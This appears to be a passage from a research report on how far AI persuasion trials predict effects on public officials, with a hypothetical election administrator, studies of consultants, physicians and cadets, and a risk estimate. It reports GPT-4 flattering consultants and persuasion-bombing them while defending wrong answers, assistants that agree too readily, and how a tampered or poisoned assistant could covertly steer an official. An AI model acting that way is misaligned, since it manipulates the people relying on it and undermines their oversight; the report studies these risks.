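| Comparison | UK dialogue trials | The administrator |
|---|---|---|
| People | Adults on a paid survey panel | An official who supervised the count |
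| Treatment | About nine minutes of argument from an AI | Possibly weeks of messages, with lies or threats among them |
| Setting | A survey taken alone | A busy office with a deputy and a lawyer nearby |
| Outcome | A rating from 0 to 100 | A signature that the law requires |

The differences in people, setting and outcome probably make an informed official harder to persuade than a panel participant, but the difference in treatment could make her easier to persuade, because a real persuader can do things that no ethics committee would allow.

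Statistical methods for carrying results over have mostly dealt with differences between the people studied and the people the results are applied to. But even if the survey company had supplied a thousand election administrators, the trial would show only what nine minutes of conversation about housing does to administrators' ratings, and the other three gaps would remain just as large. Hackenburg and colleagues ran their petition experiments because research in other fields had found that effects on attitudes and on behaviour don't always match.

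The differences between panel members and officials can also interact. A panel member who knows a lot about elections can check an AI's claim only against her memory, while an election administrator can also check office records. Knowledge may therefore protect an official at work more than an equally knowledgeable survey respondent. If so, a correction for knowledge estimated from the survey would be too small.

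### Reweighting a panel result

A moderator is a trait of the person or setting that makes an effect larger or smaller. If a trial reports its effect separately for groups that differ on a moderator, anyone can work out the average for a population with a different mix of those groups:

effect in the new population = sum of (each group's share of the new population × the effect in that group)

The table gives an invented example. A trial has sorted 1,000 panel members by how much they know about election procedure.

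| Knowledge | Effect in the trial (points) | Share of the panel | Share of officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 | 50% | 5% |
| Medium | 8 | 40% | 25% |
| High | 4 | 10% | 70% |

The average effect on the panel is 9.6 points (6.0 + 3.2 + 0.4). Weighted by the officials' shares instead, it is 5.4 points (0.6 + 2.0 + 2.8).

The second figure is also much less certain, because it depends mainly on the 100 panel members with high knowledge. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and half of each group served as controls, the margin of error is about 3 points for the panel and about 7 for the officials. The effect on officials could then be zero or larger than the panel's average.

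Reweighting assumes that people in the same group respond alike whether or not they hold office. It cannot estimate the officials' average when the panel contains nobody from one of the groups. If the trial had no one with high knowledge, the other two groups would contribute 2.6 points to that average, and the 70 percent of officials with high knowledge would contribute 0.7 times their unknown average response. The officials' average would be 2.6 points if that response were 0 and 11 points if it were 12.

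The problem is worse for one person, because the estimate depends entirely on the effect in her own group. An ordinary panel is unlikely to include anyone who has supervised a disputed count and must certify it this week. A statistical model will still produce an estimate for her by extending the trend across the groups it does have. In the example, extending the effects of 12, 8 and 4 gives an effect of 0 at the next level of knowledge, but the true effect could just as well level off at 3. The data can't distinguish these possibilities, so the model gives the same estimate either way.

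The more moderators there are, the more combinations of them will have no participants. Seven moderators (knowledge, strength of belief, accountability, advisers, suspicion, time pressure and what the person stands to lose) make 128 combinations even if each has only two levels. The 2025 UK trials had 76,977 participants, which would be about 600 per combination if they were spread evenly. They weren't, and very probably none of them matched the administrator's combination.

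### Officials and the public in the same experiments

Researchers can run the same experiment on officials and ordinary citizens instead of reweighting. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected 26 such studies, which covered 162 treatments and included politicians, civil servants and military officers. For each treatment, he compared the effect on officials with the effect on the public. He reported in 2022 that only 19 of the 162 differences (about 12 percent) were statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

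This is the best-known evidence that officials respond much as everyone else does. But a difference can fail to reach significance because the experiment was too small. Suppose a dialogue trial recruited 100 officials and 1,000 members of the public, with half of each group as controls and a standard deviation of 25 points in both groups. If the AI moved the public by 9.4 points and the officials not at all, the trial would fail to detect the difference more than half the time. Larger samples of officials are possible. Anton Peez recruited 253 US executive staffers for a paired experiment on the war in Ukraine. With that many officials, the hypothetical trial would fail to detect the difference about a quarter of the time.

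In *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, Guntermann and Lenz (2022) dropped 23 treatments that were placebos, were not political or otherwise didn't belong, and pooled similar ones. The share of significant differences between officials and the public rose to 23 percent. They also found a more basic problem in that only 28 treatments had a significant effect on the public and only 30 on the officials. When a treatment affects neither group, the two will look alike, but we can't infer from this how they would respond to one that works.

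Officials responded significantly differently from the public in 43 percent of the 28 treatments that moved the public. This figure is probably somewhat too high, because selecting significant effects favors those exaggerated by chance. The analysis also measured the size of each gap between officials and the public but not its direction, so it doesn't show that officials moved less. Still, the AI dialogues do move the public, so these 28 treatments are a better guide to the dialogues than the full 162. The chance that officials would respond differently to a persuasive AI therefore looks higher than Kertzer's 12 percent and closer to even.

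Another of Kertzer's findings gives more support for applying panel results to officials. He compared the foreign policy opinions of 5,741 American leaders and 20,479 members of the public between 1975 and 2018. After he adjusted for demographic differences, the two groups' opinions became much more similar, with a correlation of at least 0.76 in every survey. Officials' opinions may differ from the public's partly because officials are older and better educated, and reweighting can correct for that. But this finding concerns the opinions officials already hold, and is only weak evidence of how easily an argument changes them.

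### Knowledge and certainty

Knowledge can protect people from persuasion by giving them counterarguments, but it can also help them follow a complicated argument that others would not understand. People who know a field well also tend to be more confident in their own views of it and less open to other people's.

The AI trials offer only rough evidence on whether panel results carry over to informed officials. In the comparison with debaters and canvassers, the AI's lead was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue. Education is an even worse measure of what officials know about an issue, since a history degree doesn't teach a county official about ballot scanners.

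How certain people are should also affect how far they move. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, start from the standard rule for combining an old estimate with a new piece of evidence:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (new result − old estimate)

k = V ÷ (V + W)

Here k is V ÷ (V + W), where V is the variance of the person's old belief, a measure of how unsure they were, and W is the variance of the new result. Suppose two officials both expect free school meals to raise enrolment by 2 percentage points, and a study finds 6, with a standard error of 2. For an official who was fairly sure, with a standard deviation of 1 point, k is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 0.2, and the official should move to 2.8. For one with a standard deviation of 3 points, k is 9 ÷ (9 + 4), or about 0.69, and the official should move to nearly 4.8, a shift more than three times as large.

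To test whether people follow this rule, Vivalt and Coville surveyed 400 people at workshops and offices of two development banks and by video call. About a fifth were policymakers, mostly programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were aid agency staff or researchers. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of an aid programme, saw made-up results from two studies, and then assigned probabilities again. Software randomly varied whether one result was better or worse than the participant had expected, and how precise the results were.

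People who had been surer of their estimates did revise them less. But policymakers were surer than researchers even though they knew less about the programmes. Certainty, justified or not, may therefore make an official harder to persuade, even with good evidence. The administrator's confidence comes from checking the totals, but another official could be just as hard to persuade because he has never doubted himself.

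Participants also departed from the rule by changing their beliefs more on good news than on bad and by paying too little attention to how precise a result was. The ranges in which they then expected the true effect to lie were 31 percent narrower than the evidence justified. Policymakers didn't differ significantly from the other participants in either respect, but the study included only about 80 of them and could have missed a modest difference.

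The first error could help or hurt the administrator. An official who hopes her count is sound would be slow to accept bad news about it, but one whose party has just lost might welcome news of a fault in the scanners. An AI could exploit the second error by giving an official a striking number from a tiny sample.

### Evidence that officials don't want

The development programmes in that survey faced little political opposition. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017) chose a subject on which politicians disagree: whether public bodies or private companies should provide public services. They wrote to all 2,445 city councillors in Denmark, and 954 took part.

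Some councillors saw a table of parents' satisfaction with two schools and had to say which school performed better. One school had 107 satisfied parents and 32 dissatisfied ones, and the other had 47 and 9. The first had more satisfied parents, but the second had the higher satisfaction rate, 84 percent against 77. When the schools were labelled "School A" and "School B", about three quarters of the councillors got such questions right, and their politics made no difference.

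Other councillors saw the same figures labelled as a public school and a private school, or similar figures about road maintenance. Between 84 and 98 percent answered correctly when the better performer was the kind of supplier they strongly preferred, but only 38 to 61 percent did when it was the kind they most opposed. They could read the table, but many stopped at their first impression if they liked what it suggested. A similar experiment on 1,006 Danish citizens found much the same bias on the school question, with no significant difference between citizens and councillors.

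In another experiment, Baekgaard and colleagues gave councillors one, three or five lines of figures that all supported the same conclusion, expecting that more evidence would overcome the bias. Instead, the influence of prior attitudes seemed to grow with more lines, though the increase was clear only when the private provider did better. This may be a problem for an AI that persuades by presenting many facts.

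Their statistical estimates suggest a milder interpretation. Among councillors who most favoured private provision, going from one line of evidence to five raised the share of correct answers from about 77 to 92 percent. Among those who most favoured public provision, the share fell from about 50 to 42 percent, which may well be due to chance. Most of the growth in bias came from people getting better at reading evidence they liked, and the extra evidence probably did the others little harm.

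Unlike a table, an AI could also point out to a councillor that he has compared totals instead of rates. He would then have to accept the figures or find another reason to reject them. The conspiracy dialogues lowered belief partly by answering objections in this way. The Danish results are therefore good evidence that officials read facts selectively, but weaker evidence that they would resist an opponent who pointed this out.

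Having to justify a judgment can make politicians less careful, although it seems to have the opposite effect on ordinary people. When Danish councillors knew they would have to defend their reading of a similar table to someone who disagreed, the gap in accuracy between welcome and unwelcome results grew from 35 to 54 percentage points. Among members of the public it shrank from 51 to 34, though that change could be due to chance. The effect on politicians came mainly from those who had served more than one term, perhaps because they had learned to treat a demand for reasons as the start of a debate.

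Accountability could therefore push the administrator in either direction. If she sees herself as a neutral official who must satisfy a judge, expecting to explain herself should make her recheck the records. If she won her post as a party's candidate and expects to explain herself to its supporters, she may look for arguments on their side. People in the AI trials answered in private and had nobody to satisfy. The nearest evidence comes from the conspiracy experiments, where an AI raised people's private belief much more than their willingness to post about it.

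### Brazilian mayors and American legislators

In a few field experiments, researchers have tried to change what officials do in office. The most encouraging result for anyone who hopes that evidence affects policy comes from *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021). The researchers worked with Brazil's national confederation of municipalities, which trains and represents local governments.

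Their first experiment measured the beliefs of 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, who estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own town. Each then had a chance to learn the result of a real study. On average, officials were willing to give up the equivalent of about $36 in lottery tickets to see it. Those who saw the result moved their estimates towards it on average, and more so when the study was larger, though about a quarter did not change their estimates at all. Unlike the Danish councillors, they showed little sign of rejecting results that contradicted their estimates, perhaps because the programme was not associated with any party.

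The second experiment followed 1,818 mayors at a convention. Hjort and colleagues invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Of those invited, 37.9 percent came. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked officials in each town whether it was sending such letters. Attending the session raised the chance that a town was sending them by 10 percentage points. In the control group, 32 percent of towns were sending them.

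This experiment covers all five links in the administrator's chain, from reaching an official to action. About 334 of the 881 invited mayors attended, and about 33 of them adopted the letters as a result, so the invitations changed policy in about 4 percent of the invited towns. The change in beliefs lasted for more than a year and spread to the towns' tax staff. This result counts against the view that officials ignore evidence.

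But nearly all the conditions favoured adoption. The letters were cheap, and a third of towns already used them. Vivalt and Coville mention that the mayors also received template letters, so they had less work to do. The invitation came from an organization the mayors belonged to, which helps explain why 38 percent accepted, while only 0.9 percent of undecided voters in Wisconsin answered the texts. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a plain recommendation without research behind it might have worked as well. None of the mayors had to break a law, and term-limited mayors were as likely to adopt the letters as those who could run again, which suggests the decision carried little electoral risk.

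In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer report four field experiments in which three lobbyists offered policy expertise to legislators in two American states. They found no evidence that this affected either of two public measures of the legislators' positions. Even a large state legislature has only a few hundred members, so experiments like these can miss a small effect. The results still count against the idea that a well-informed professional can usually change a legislator's public position by supplying facts.

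One reading of the two studies is that officials respond to information much as other people do, and that the lobbyists' information was weak or redundant. Legislators hear from many interested parties, so one more briefing may add little, whereas the mayors may never have seen research on reminder letters. The other reading is that officials resist persuasion on positions that have political allies and opponents. Party leaders, donors and voters can see a legislator's public position on a bill, while a mayor who starts sending reminder letters faces almost no opposition.

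Both readings are probably partly true, and under both, the administrator's case resembles the legislators' more than the mayors'. An AI's claims about her count would be new to her only if they were false or trivial, and delaying certification would immediately turn people against her. An official choosing between two ballot printers is closer to the mayors, and a result from an ordinary panel may be a fair first guess for that decision.

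### Who is speaking and who else is in the room

The mayors had reason to trust the people who ran their session, while a legislator knows that somebody pays the lobbyist. Suspicion of a persuader's motives usually weakens persuasion, but the AI trials suggest that it seldom eliminates the effect. When Americans were told before talking to ChatGPT that it might be politically biased, the most effective version of the warning reduced the chatbot's success in correcting misconceptions by 28 percent (95 percent interval, 16 to 40). If an ordinary dialogue moves opinion by 9.4 points, a cut of that size still leaves 6.8.

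Distrust of AI also gives only limited protection. People with little trust in AI still changed their minds in the conspiracy experiments, and so did people who thought they were talking to a human expert. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that people familiar with how AI models work seem harder for the models to persuade, possibly because they expect mistakes. An official who uses an AI model every day might be warier for the same reason, or might have come to rely on it.

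Participants in the trials had little reason to be suspicious, so the results may understate how much suspicion can weaken persuasion. They knew that researchers were running the conversation, and few people would suspect a university of wanting to overturn an election. Three days before her deadline, a message urging the administrator to delay certification would make her wonder who sent it. A persuader could avoid this by not appearing to argue. Jacob Teeny, a psychologist who studies persuasion, told Science News that someone might ask a chatbot about dinner and be told that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite. The administrator might similarly ask an assistant to summarize her incident reports and get a summary that omits the harmless explanations.

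Her advisers could catch the omission. In *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, Vivalt, Coville and Kc asked policymakers to choose between programmes that differed in their evidence and in who recommended them. Policymakers would accept a programme whose estimated effect on school enrolment was 5.0 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended it. That difference is larger than the average gain of 4.4 points in 36 studies of cash payments to families who keep their children in school, which Vivalt and Coville describe in their own work.

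If the administrator gives her deputy's advice anything like this weight, a dialogue that would move her by 9 points in a survey might have no effect once the two have talked. None of the standard AI trials let participants consult a colleague before their second rating, so this is a guess based on a different kind of decision. It also depends on the colleague staying independent. Vivalt and Coville note that senior policymakers often have no time to read research and rely on briefings from people lower down. A persuader who can't reach the official could try the person who writes her briefing, and the official would then hear the persuader's view from an adviser whose authority she respects. In Brazil, beliefs spread within the town hall in the other direction, from the mayor to the tax office.

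### Time pressure and personal cost

A deadline leaves less time to check claims, which should help an AI that makes many of them quickly. The slowed-down AI's weaker results are tentative evidence for this. But a deadline also leaves less time for a conversation. People under pressure tend to do what they were already going to do, and the administrator was already going to sign the certificate, because her staff have prepared it and the law specifies when to sign it. Time pressure would be more dangerous for an official whose default is to do nothing, such as a judge who must act by midnight to stop an unlawful order.

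The panels provide less evidence about personal risk than about any other moderator. Participants risked no more than a bonus of a pound or an email address on a petition. Reweighting the results can't show how people would respond if they risked prosecution, because no group in any trial faced anything similar. Personal risk seems clearly to make persuasion harder when it comes from doing what the AI urges. People who would lose their post for delaying, for example, should need much better evidence before they delay.

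But holding office can also make it attractive to entrench one's own party in power. Curtis Bram, of the University of Texas at Dallas, ran five experiments with local politicians, state legislators and members of the public, and found that all three groups were similarly willing to do this when they had the opportunity. This willingness was strongest among committed ideologues, politicians in very competitive districts, and people who saw their opponents as especially threatening. Local elected officials seemed to care more about their party winning the next presidential election than about opposing bans on their political rivals.

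These experiments measured what people were willing to do without anyone trying to persuade them, but they are still a reason not to assume that holding office restrains people. The administrator in a county whose votes will decide the election works in the kind of close contest where Bram found the tendency strongest. If she wants the trailing candidate to win, her position gives her a reason to delay, despite her legal duty not to. An AI would not have to move such an official as far as one who didn't care who won, so a survey panel's average effect would understate the danger in such cases.

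## How experts and professionals respond to AI arguments

Researchers have studied how consultants, doctors and army cadets respond to AI advice, some of it wrong. These professionals and cadets know their work far better than a survey participant knows housing policy. None of them held public office, but their situation resembles the election administrator's more than a paid chat about rents does.

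### Consultants who challenged GPT-4

In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Steven Randazzo and colleagues studied Boston Consulting Group consultants as they used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that the researchers logged every exchange, 4,339 prompts in all, and looked at what happened when 72 consultants tried to check the model's suggestions.

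GPT-4 defended its first answer more strongly the harder the consultants challenged it. At first it added statistics and comparisons. If they kept pressing, it apologized, flattered them and assured them that it had been thorough, but kept the same conclusion. Later replies mixed claims of credibility with more logical argument and a friendly "we". Unlike the models in the UK trials, GPT-4 was not told to persuade anyone.

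The logs are good evidence of how GPT-4 wrote when professionals challenged it, but much weaker evidence of how far those replies changed anyone's mind. Measuring that would take a comparison group whose AI answered challenges neutrally. Nobody randomly assigned consultants to challenge GPT-4 forcefully or gently, and those who challenged it most forcefully may have started with the weakest answers. A person who asks for a justification expects figures, and an honest analyst with a sound recommendation would supply them too. Walsh reports that GPT-4 argued for its suggestions even when they were wrong, but Stephen Downes, who writes about learning technology, doubts that the task had a correct answer. He also points out that the model dates from 2023.

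Even so, the study gives reason not to treat an AI's defence of its own answer as a check on that answer. If the administrator asked an assistant whether it was sure about a scanner fault, she might get ten more claims about scanners, and in the dialogue trials persuasion rose with the number of claims. Other assistants agree too readily with the user, especially when they remember earlier conversations. She therefore can't tell whether an answer is right from whether the assistant defends it or backs down.

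The study included 244 consultants, according to Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026). If the 72 were the ones among them who tried to check GPT-4's answers, about seven in ten never challenged it.

### Persuasion and automation bias

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without enough checking. It differs from persuasion, in which a person considers some reasons and comes to believe the conclusion, because someone with automation bias may not have read any reasons. The two can look the same from outside, since the person ends up with the machine's answer in both cases. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites work by Parasuraman and Manzey that explains automation bias as a problem of limited attention.

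Software that compares ballot totals might wrongly flag the administrator's county, and she might delay certification without opening the records. Or it might flag nothing, and she might miss a real discrepancy that she would once have found by hand. Knowing the counterarguments would help her resist a persuader, but it wouldn't prevent either mistake if she accepted the software's output without thinking about it.

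*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that comes close to testing automation bias alone. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 percent to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones.

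The suggestion was a rating with no supporting argument, so persuasion can hardly explain the drop. Experience helped, but even the best radiologists lost 37 points after only ten correct suggestions. The administrator would trust an assistant far more than that after it had served her well for a year. But unlike the radiologists, who had nothing else to consult, she has her records.

Explaining AI advice doesn't reliably keep professionals from being misled by it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a randomized experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify, and that junior staff and non-specialists agree with wrong answers more often.

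### Physicians who could read the sources

Doctors don't always defer, however. Goh and colleagues randomly gave some of 50 physicians access to a language model while they worked through written cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those with access scored 76 percent and those without scored 74, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Access may have helped so little because the physicians decided what to ask and when, while the radiologists saw a rating every time.

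Physicians have benefited more from AI in newer trials. *AI Consilium* reports that in a 2026 randomized trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved diagnoses whether physicians used it for a first or a second opinion.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, looked more closely at when physicians change their minds. They built CORA, an AI system that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. Each of 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions alone. For each question, they then saw CORA's answer and citations, judged whether each citation supported the answer, and could revise their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

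The table covers the cases in which either the physician or CORA was wrong at first and the other was right.

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician gave up the right answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

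These physicians rejected nearly all the wrong answers that seemed to lack support, so they were not following the AI blindly. Apparent evidence misled them, which makes their errors look more like persuasion than inattention. But the bottom row covers only 48 decisions, and the citations were not randomly assigned, so physicians who were already wavering may have been more likely to find support in a source.

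An official who insists on seeing sources could make the same mistake if an AI cited a real scanner log for a conclusion the log doesn't justify.

How alarming such results look depends on which cases researchers count. The physicians gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one in 17 of the 48 cases where that could happen, or 35 percent. That was only 2 percent of all 736 decisions, because CORA was usually right. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) uses the broader count for medical experts who judged tissue samples with AI help. They abandoned a correct judgment for wrong AI advice in about 7 percent of 560 assessments, with or without time pressure, although their errors seemed to be larger under pressure. A hospital that wants to know how many patients an AI will harm needs the share of all decisions. The narrower share matters more for the administrator, because someone trying to mislead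 her would make sure the advice was wrong on the decisions that mattered.

### Cadets and aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the best-known work on automation bias in national security, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a task that takes seconds: deciding whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After each answer, most participants got a recommendation from an adviser described as an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Each recommendation was randomly set to be right or wrong.

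People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. They had a 25 percent chance of switching after AI advice, compared with about 20 percent for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16 percent for those with the most. Some of the advice was right, so switching was not always a mistake. Still, the pattern suggests that an official who has just started using AI may rely on it more than one who has never tried it.

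In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could verify the answer themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the comparison group. The denominator seems to include trials in which the AI was right. When only trials with wrong advice were counted, and after adjustment for several differences between the groups, the estimates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the comparison group.

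Cadets also switched almost twice as often when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing as when testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to them. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible, and the cadets may have learned to do so in training. But the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was far more familiar. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77 percent of the time and the public 52 percent, barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, and a statistical adjustment may not fully correct for this difference in accuracy.

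Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make excessive distrust much more common than excessive trust. That figure is doubtful because the analysis appears to include people who were right from the start, agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. Each cadet had five easy rounds, and four of the nine conditions used AI advice, so the 236 cadets should have received AI advice in about 524 easy rounds. The analysis covers 516 trials, close to that total.

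Excessive distrust is still dangerous. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. In 2003, by contrast, Patriot missile systems misidentified aircraft, which contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Officers who approve targets on a screen face a task similar to identifying aircraft, whereas the administrator has days to decide.

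### Four months of argument without AI

Informed people can also read hundreds of arguments and hardly change their minds. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which participants estimated the chance of human extinction and other disasters. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-month, four-stage process with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions). The organizers rewarded participants for writing explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

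Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent and the median superforecaster at 1 percent. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. In the abstract of the full report, *Forecasting existential risks*, Karger (2023) calls it puzzling that rational forecasters with a reason to persuade each other did not converge after exchanging millions of words.

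A gap of 5 percentage points is large for people near the bottom of the scale. The odds of extinction are 1 to 99 at 1 percent and 6 to 94 at 6 percent, so a superforecaster would have to multiply the odds by about 6.3 to agree with the experts. A shift of 9 points, the average in the UK trials, would have raised the superforecasters' estimate to 10 percent, well above the experts' 6 percent. This is another reason not to add a panel's average shift to a very low estimate like the administrator's.

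The participants may not have changed their minds because they already knew the main arguments and had weighed them. They also could not settle the question, since nobody can check a forecast for 2100 today the way the administrator can check a count. In the comments on the announcement, participants suggest more ordinary reasons. One recalled that feedback often took more than a week, by which time the details were hard to remember. Another had never seen people change their minds much in written comment threads and wanted to talk on calls instead. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

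An AI would remove several of these obstacles because it could answer in seconds, read every note and stay until the end. The tournament tested slow written debate between people, so it provides little evidence about dialogue with an AI. Everyone in the tournament also heard from opponents, while participants in the AI trials usually heard one side. A fair test would recruit the same kinds of people, give some of them an AI that argued for the other group's estimate, and have the rest use the comment threads.

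### Officials who ask a chatbot

Many officials already consult AI, so its arguments can reach them through tools they already use. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens Industri in August 2025 that he used AI tools, according to Il Blog di Beppe Grillo's *Quando il politico consulta ChatGPT, il caso del primo ministro svedese* (2025). *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (Han, 2026) reports that US Senator Tommy Tuberville asks ChatGPT about public health insurance during long drives. President Donald Trump has said that he uses AI but would not say how. In Britain, an aide asked ChatGPT for feedback on a draft speech before Prime Minister Andy Burnham addressed his party in Wales. The government said nobody used the suggestions, according to EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft*.

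South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, wanted the heads of the national investigation and prosecution agencies to attend cabinet meetings, and critics said this threatened the agencies' independence. In October 2026, he posted a reply from Google's Gemini that dismissed the objection as sophistry. *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026) describes how opposition politicians then posted Gemini answers that they said supported their side. The newspaper Chosun Ilbo also asked Gemini, and got the answer that such agency heads do not, in principle, attend. *事关国政，李在明：我问过AI了* (观察者网, 2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, reports both that answer and the one Lee posted.

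Gemini probably didn't change Lee's mind. His office said he had set out the same view at a cabinet meeting on 13 October and had used AI only to check legal facts (박, 2026, *靑 “대통령, AI에 국정 기대는 것 아냐”*). Gemini gave him an apparently neutral authority for something he already believed. A chatbot could do the same for an official who privately suspects a faulty count.

Ordinary civil servants' use of AI attracts less attention but may matter more. Hosford (2026) reports in *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* that Irish civil servants may use certain AI tools, but not to generate answers to questions from members of parliament or journalists. The UK's Home Office uses two generative AI tools in every asylum decision, one to summarize the case and one to search policy. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation published in October 2026 by the campaign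 group Open Rights Group, found that the department's experts checked only 0.3 percent of the summaries produced between April and July. Asylum decisions have legal force, and an official who reads only the summary can't notice what it leaves out.

When the administrator asks an AI assistant for advice, the answer has already passed the first two links in her chain, reach and engagement, and it doesn't arouse the suspicion that a stranger's message urging delay would. But she chooses the question, and an ordinary assistant isn't set up to influence whether she certifies. To use her assistant to persuade her to delay, somebody would have to control the model, change its instructions or plant misleading material in the documents it reads. That is harder than sending a text message, but if it worked, she would be much less likely to notice.

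### Checking the advice

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, asked about Lee's case, said that powerful people need a network around them that holds them to account. In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, Bryson (2026) also warns that the sources a chatbot lists may not be the ones behind its answer, though readers can still look them up and see whether they agree. The team that studied the consultants recommends checking facts outside the chat and suggests using a separate AI as a judge, only to criticize the first one's output.

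A second checker helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. Suppose that each of two checkers misses a misleading summary with probability m, and that their misses have a correlation of c. Then

chance that both miss it = m² + c × m × (1 − m)

If two AIs each miss one doctored summary in five, both miss the same one 4 percent of the time when their errors are unrelated, 12 percent when the correlation is 0.5, and 20 percent when they always fail together. Two copies of one model reading the same doctored summary could come close to 20 percent. The second AI should therefore come from a different developer, work from the original incident reports, and get a neutral question without the first AI's argument. Asking for the best case on each side would also have exposed the disagreement between Gemini's answers in Korea within minutes.

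The administrator's deputy and an AI are likely to make different mistakes, unless the deputy reads the AI's answer first. He could keep his judgment independent by examining the records and writing down his own view before he sees that answer. This would protect him only partly, because the dermatology physicians also recorded their answers first, and some of them still gave up correct ones.

Checking a random sample of summaries, as the Home Office does, can show how often they go wrong across thousands of cases. It does little for any single decision, because at a sampling rate of 0.3 percent an expert checks only about 1 in 330 summaries. When a county's certificate will settle an election, someone needs to check the summary for that case.

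## Estimating the effect on one official and testing the estimate

No experiment has measured how often an AI could talk an official into delaying certification, so we can only estimate the effect on the administrator by multiplying the chances of the five links in her chain: reach, engagement, shift, persistence and action. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) reasoned about voters in a similar way in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, with separate steps for receiving a message and accepting it.

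### Multiplying the five links

The table gives a low and a high probability for each link. They are illustrative guesses, not measurements. Each is conditional on the links before it, so the 0.4 for engagement is the chance that she replies if a message has reached her.

| Link | Low | High | High ÷ low | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 | Impostors who contacted ministers |
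| Engagement | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.0 | Texts to voters, invitations to mayors |
| Shift | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.0 | Many large trials on the public |
| Persistence | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.4 | A few follow-ups, mostly weeks or months later |
| Action | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | Petitions and small donations |

The low values give 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.002, or 0.2 percent. The high values give 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.067, or 6.7 percent, about 34 times as much. Most of that gap comes from uncertainty about shift and action. If we knew those two values, the high estimate would be only about 4.5 times the low one.

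Shift has by far the most evidence, but the trials mainly report average changes, and the table requires the chance of a change large enough to affect a decision. When GPT-4o argued for a conspiracy theory in the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, 7 percent of participants moved by at least 40 points. A value of 0.1 is therefore plausible for an undecided official. It is probably much too high for the administrator, who has checked her count and puts the chance of a serious error at 2 percent. Replacing it with 0.01 lowers the estimate to 0.02 percent, or 1 in 5,000.

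The engagement values apply only if she has some reason to answer. In Wisconsin, 0.9 percent of the voters who got a text from a virtual assistant replied. If she were only as likely to reply as they were, the low estimate would fall to about 1 in 22,000.

An assistant she already uses would easily reach and engage her. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested this kind of covert persuasion on 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of quiet argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of the policy question, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points.

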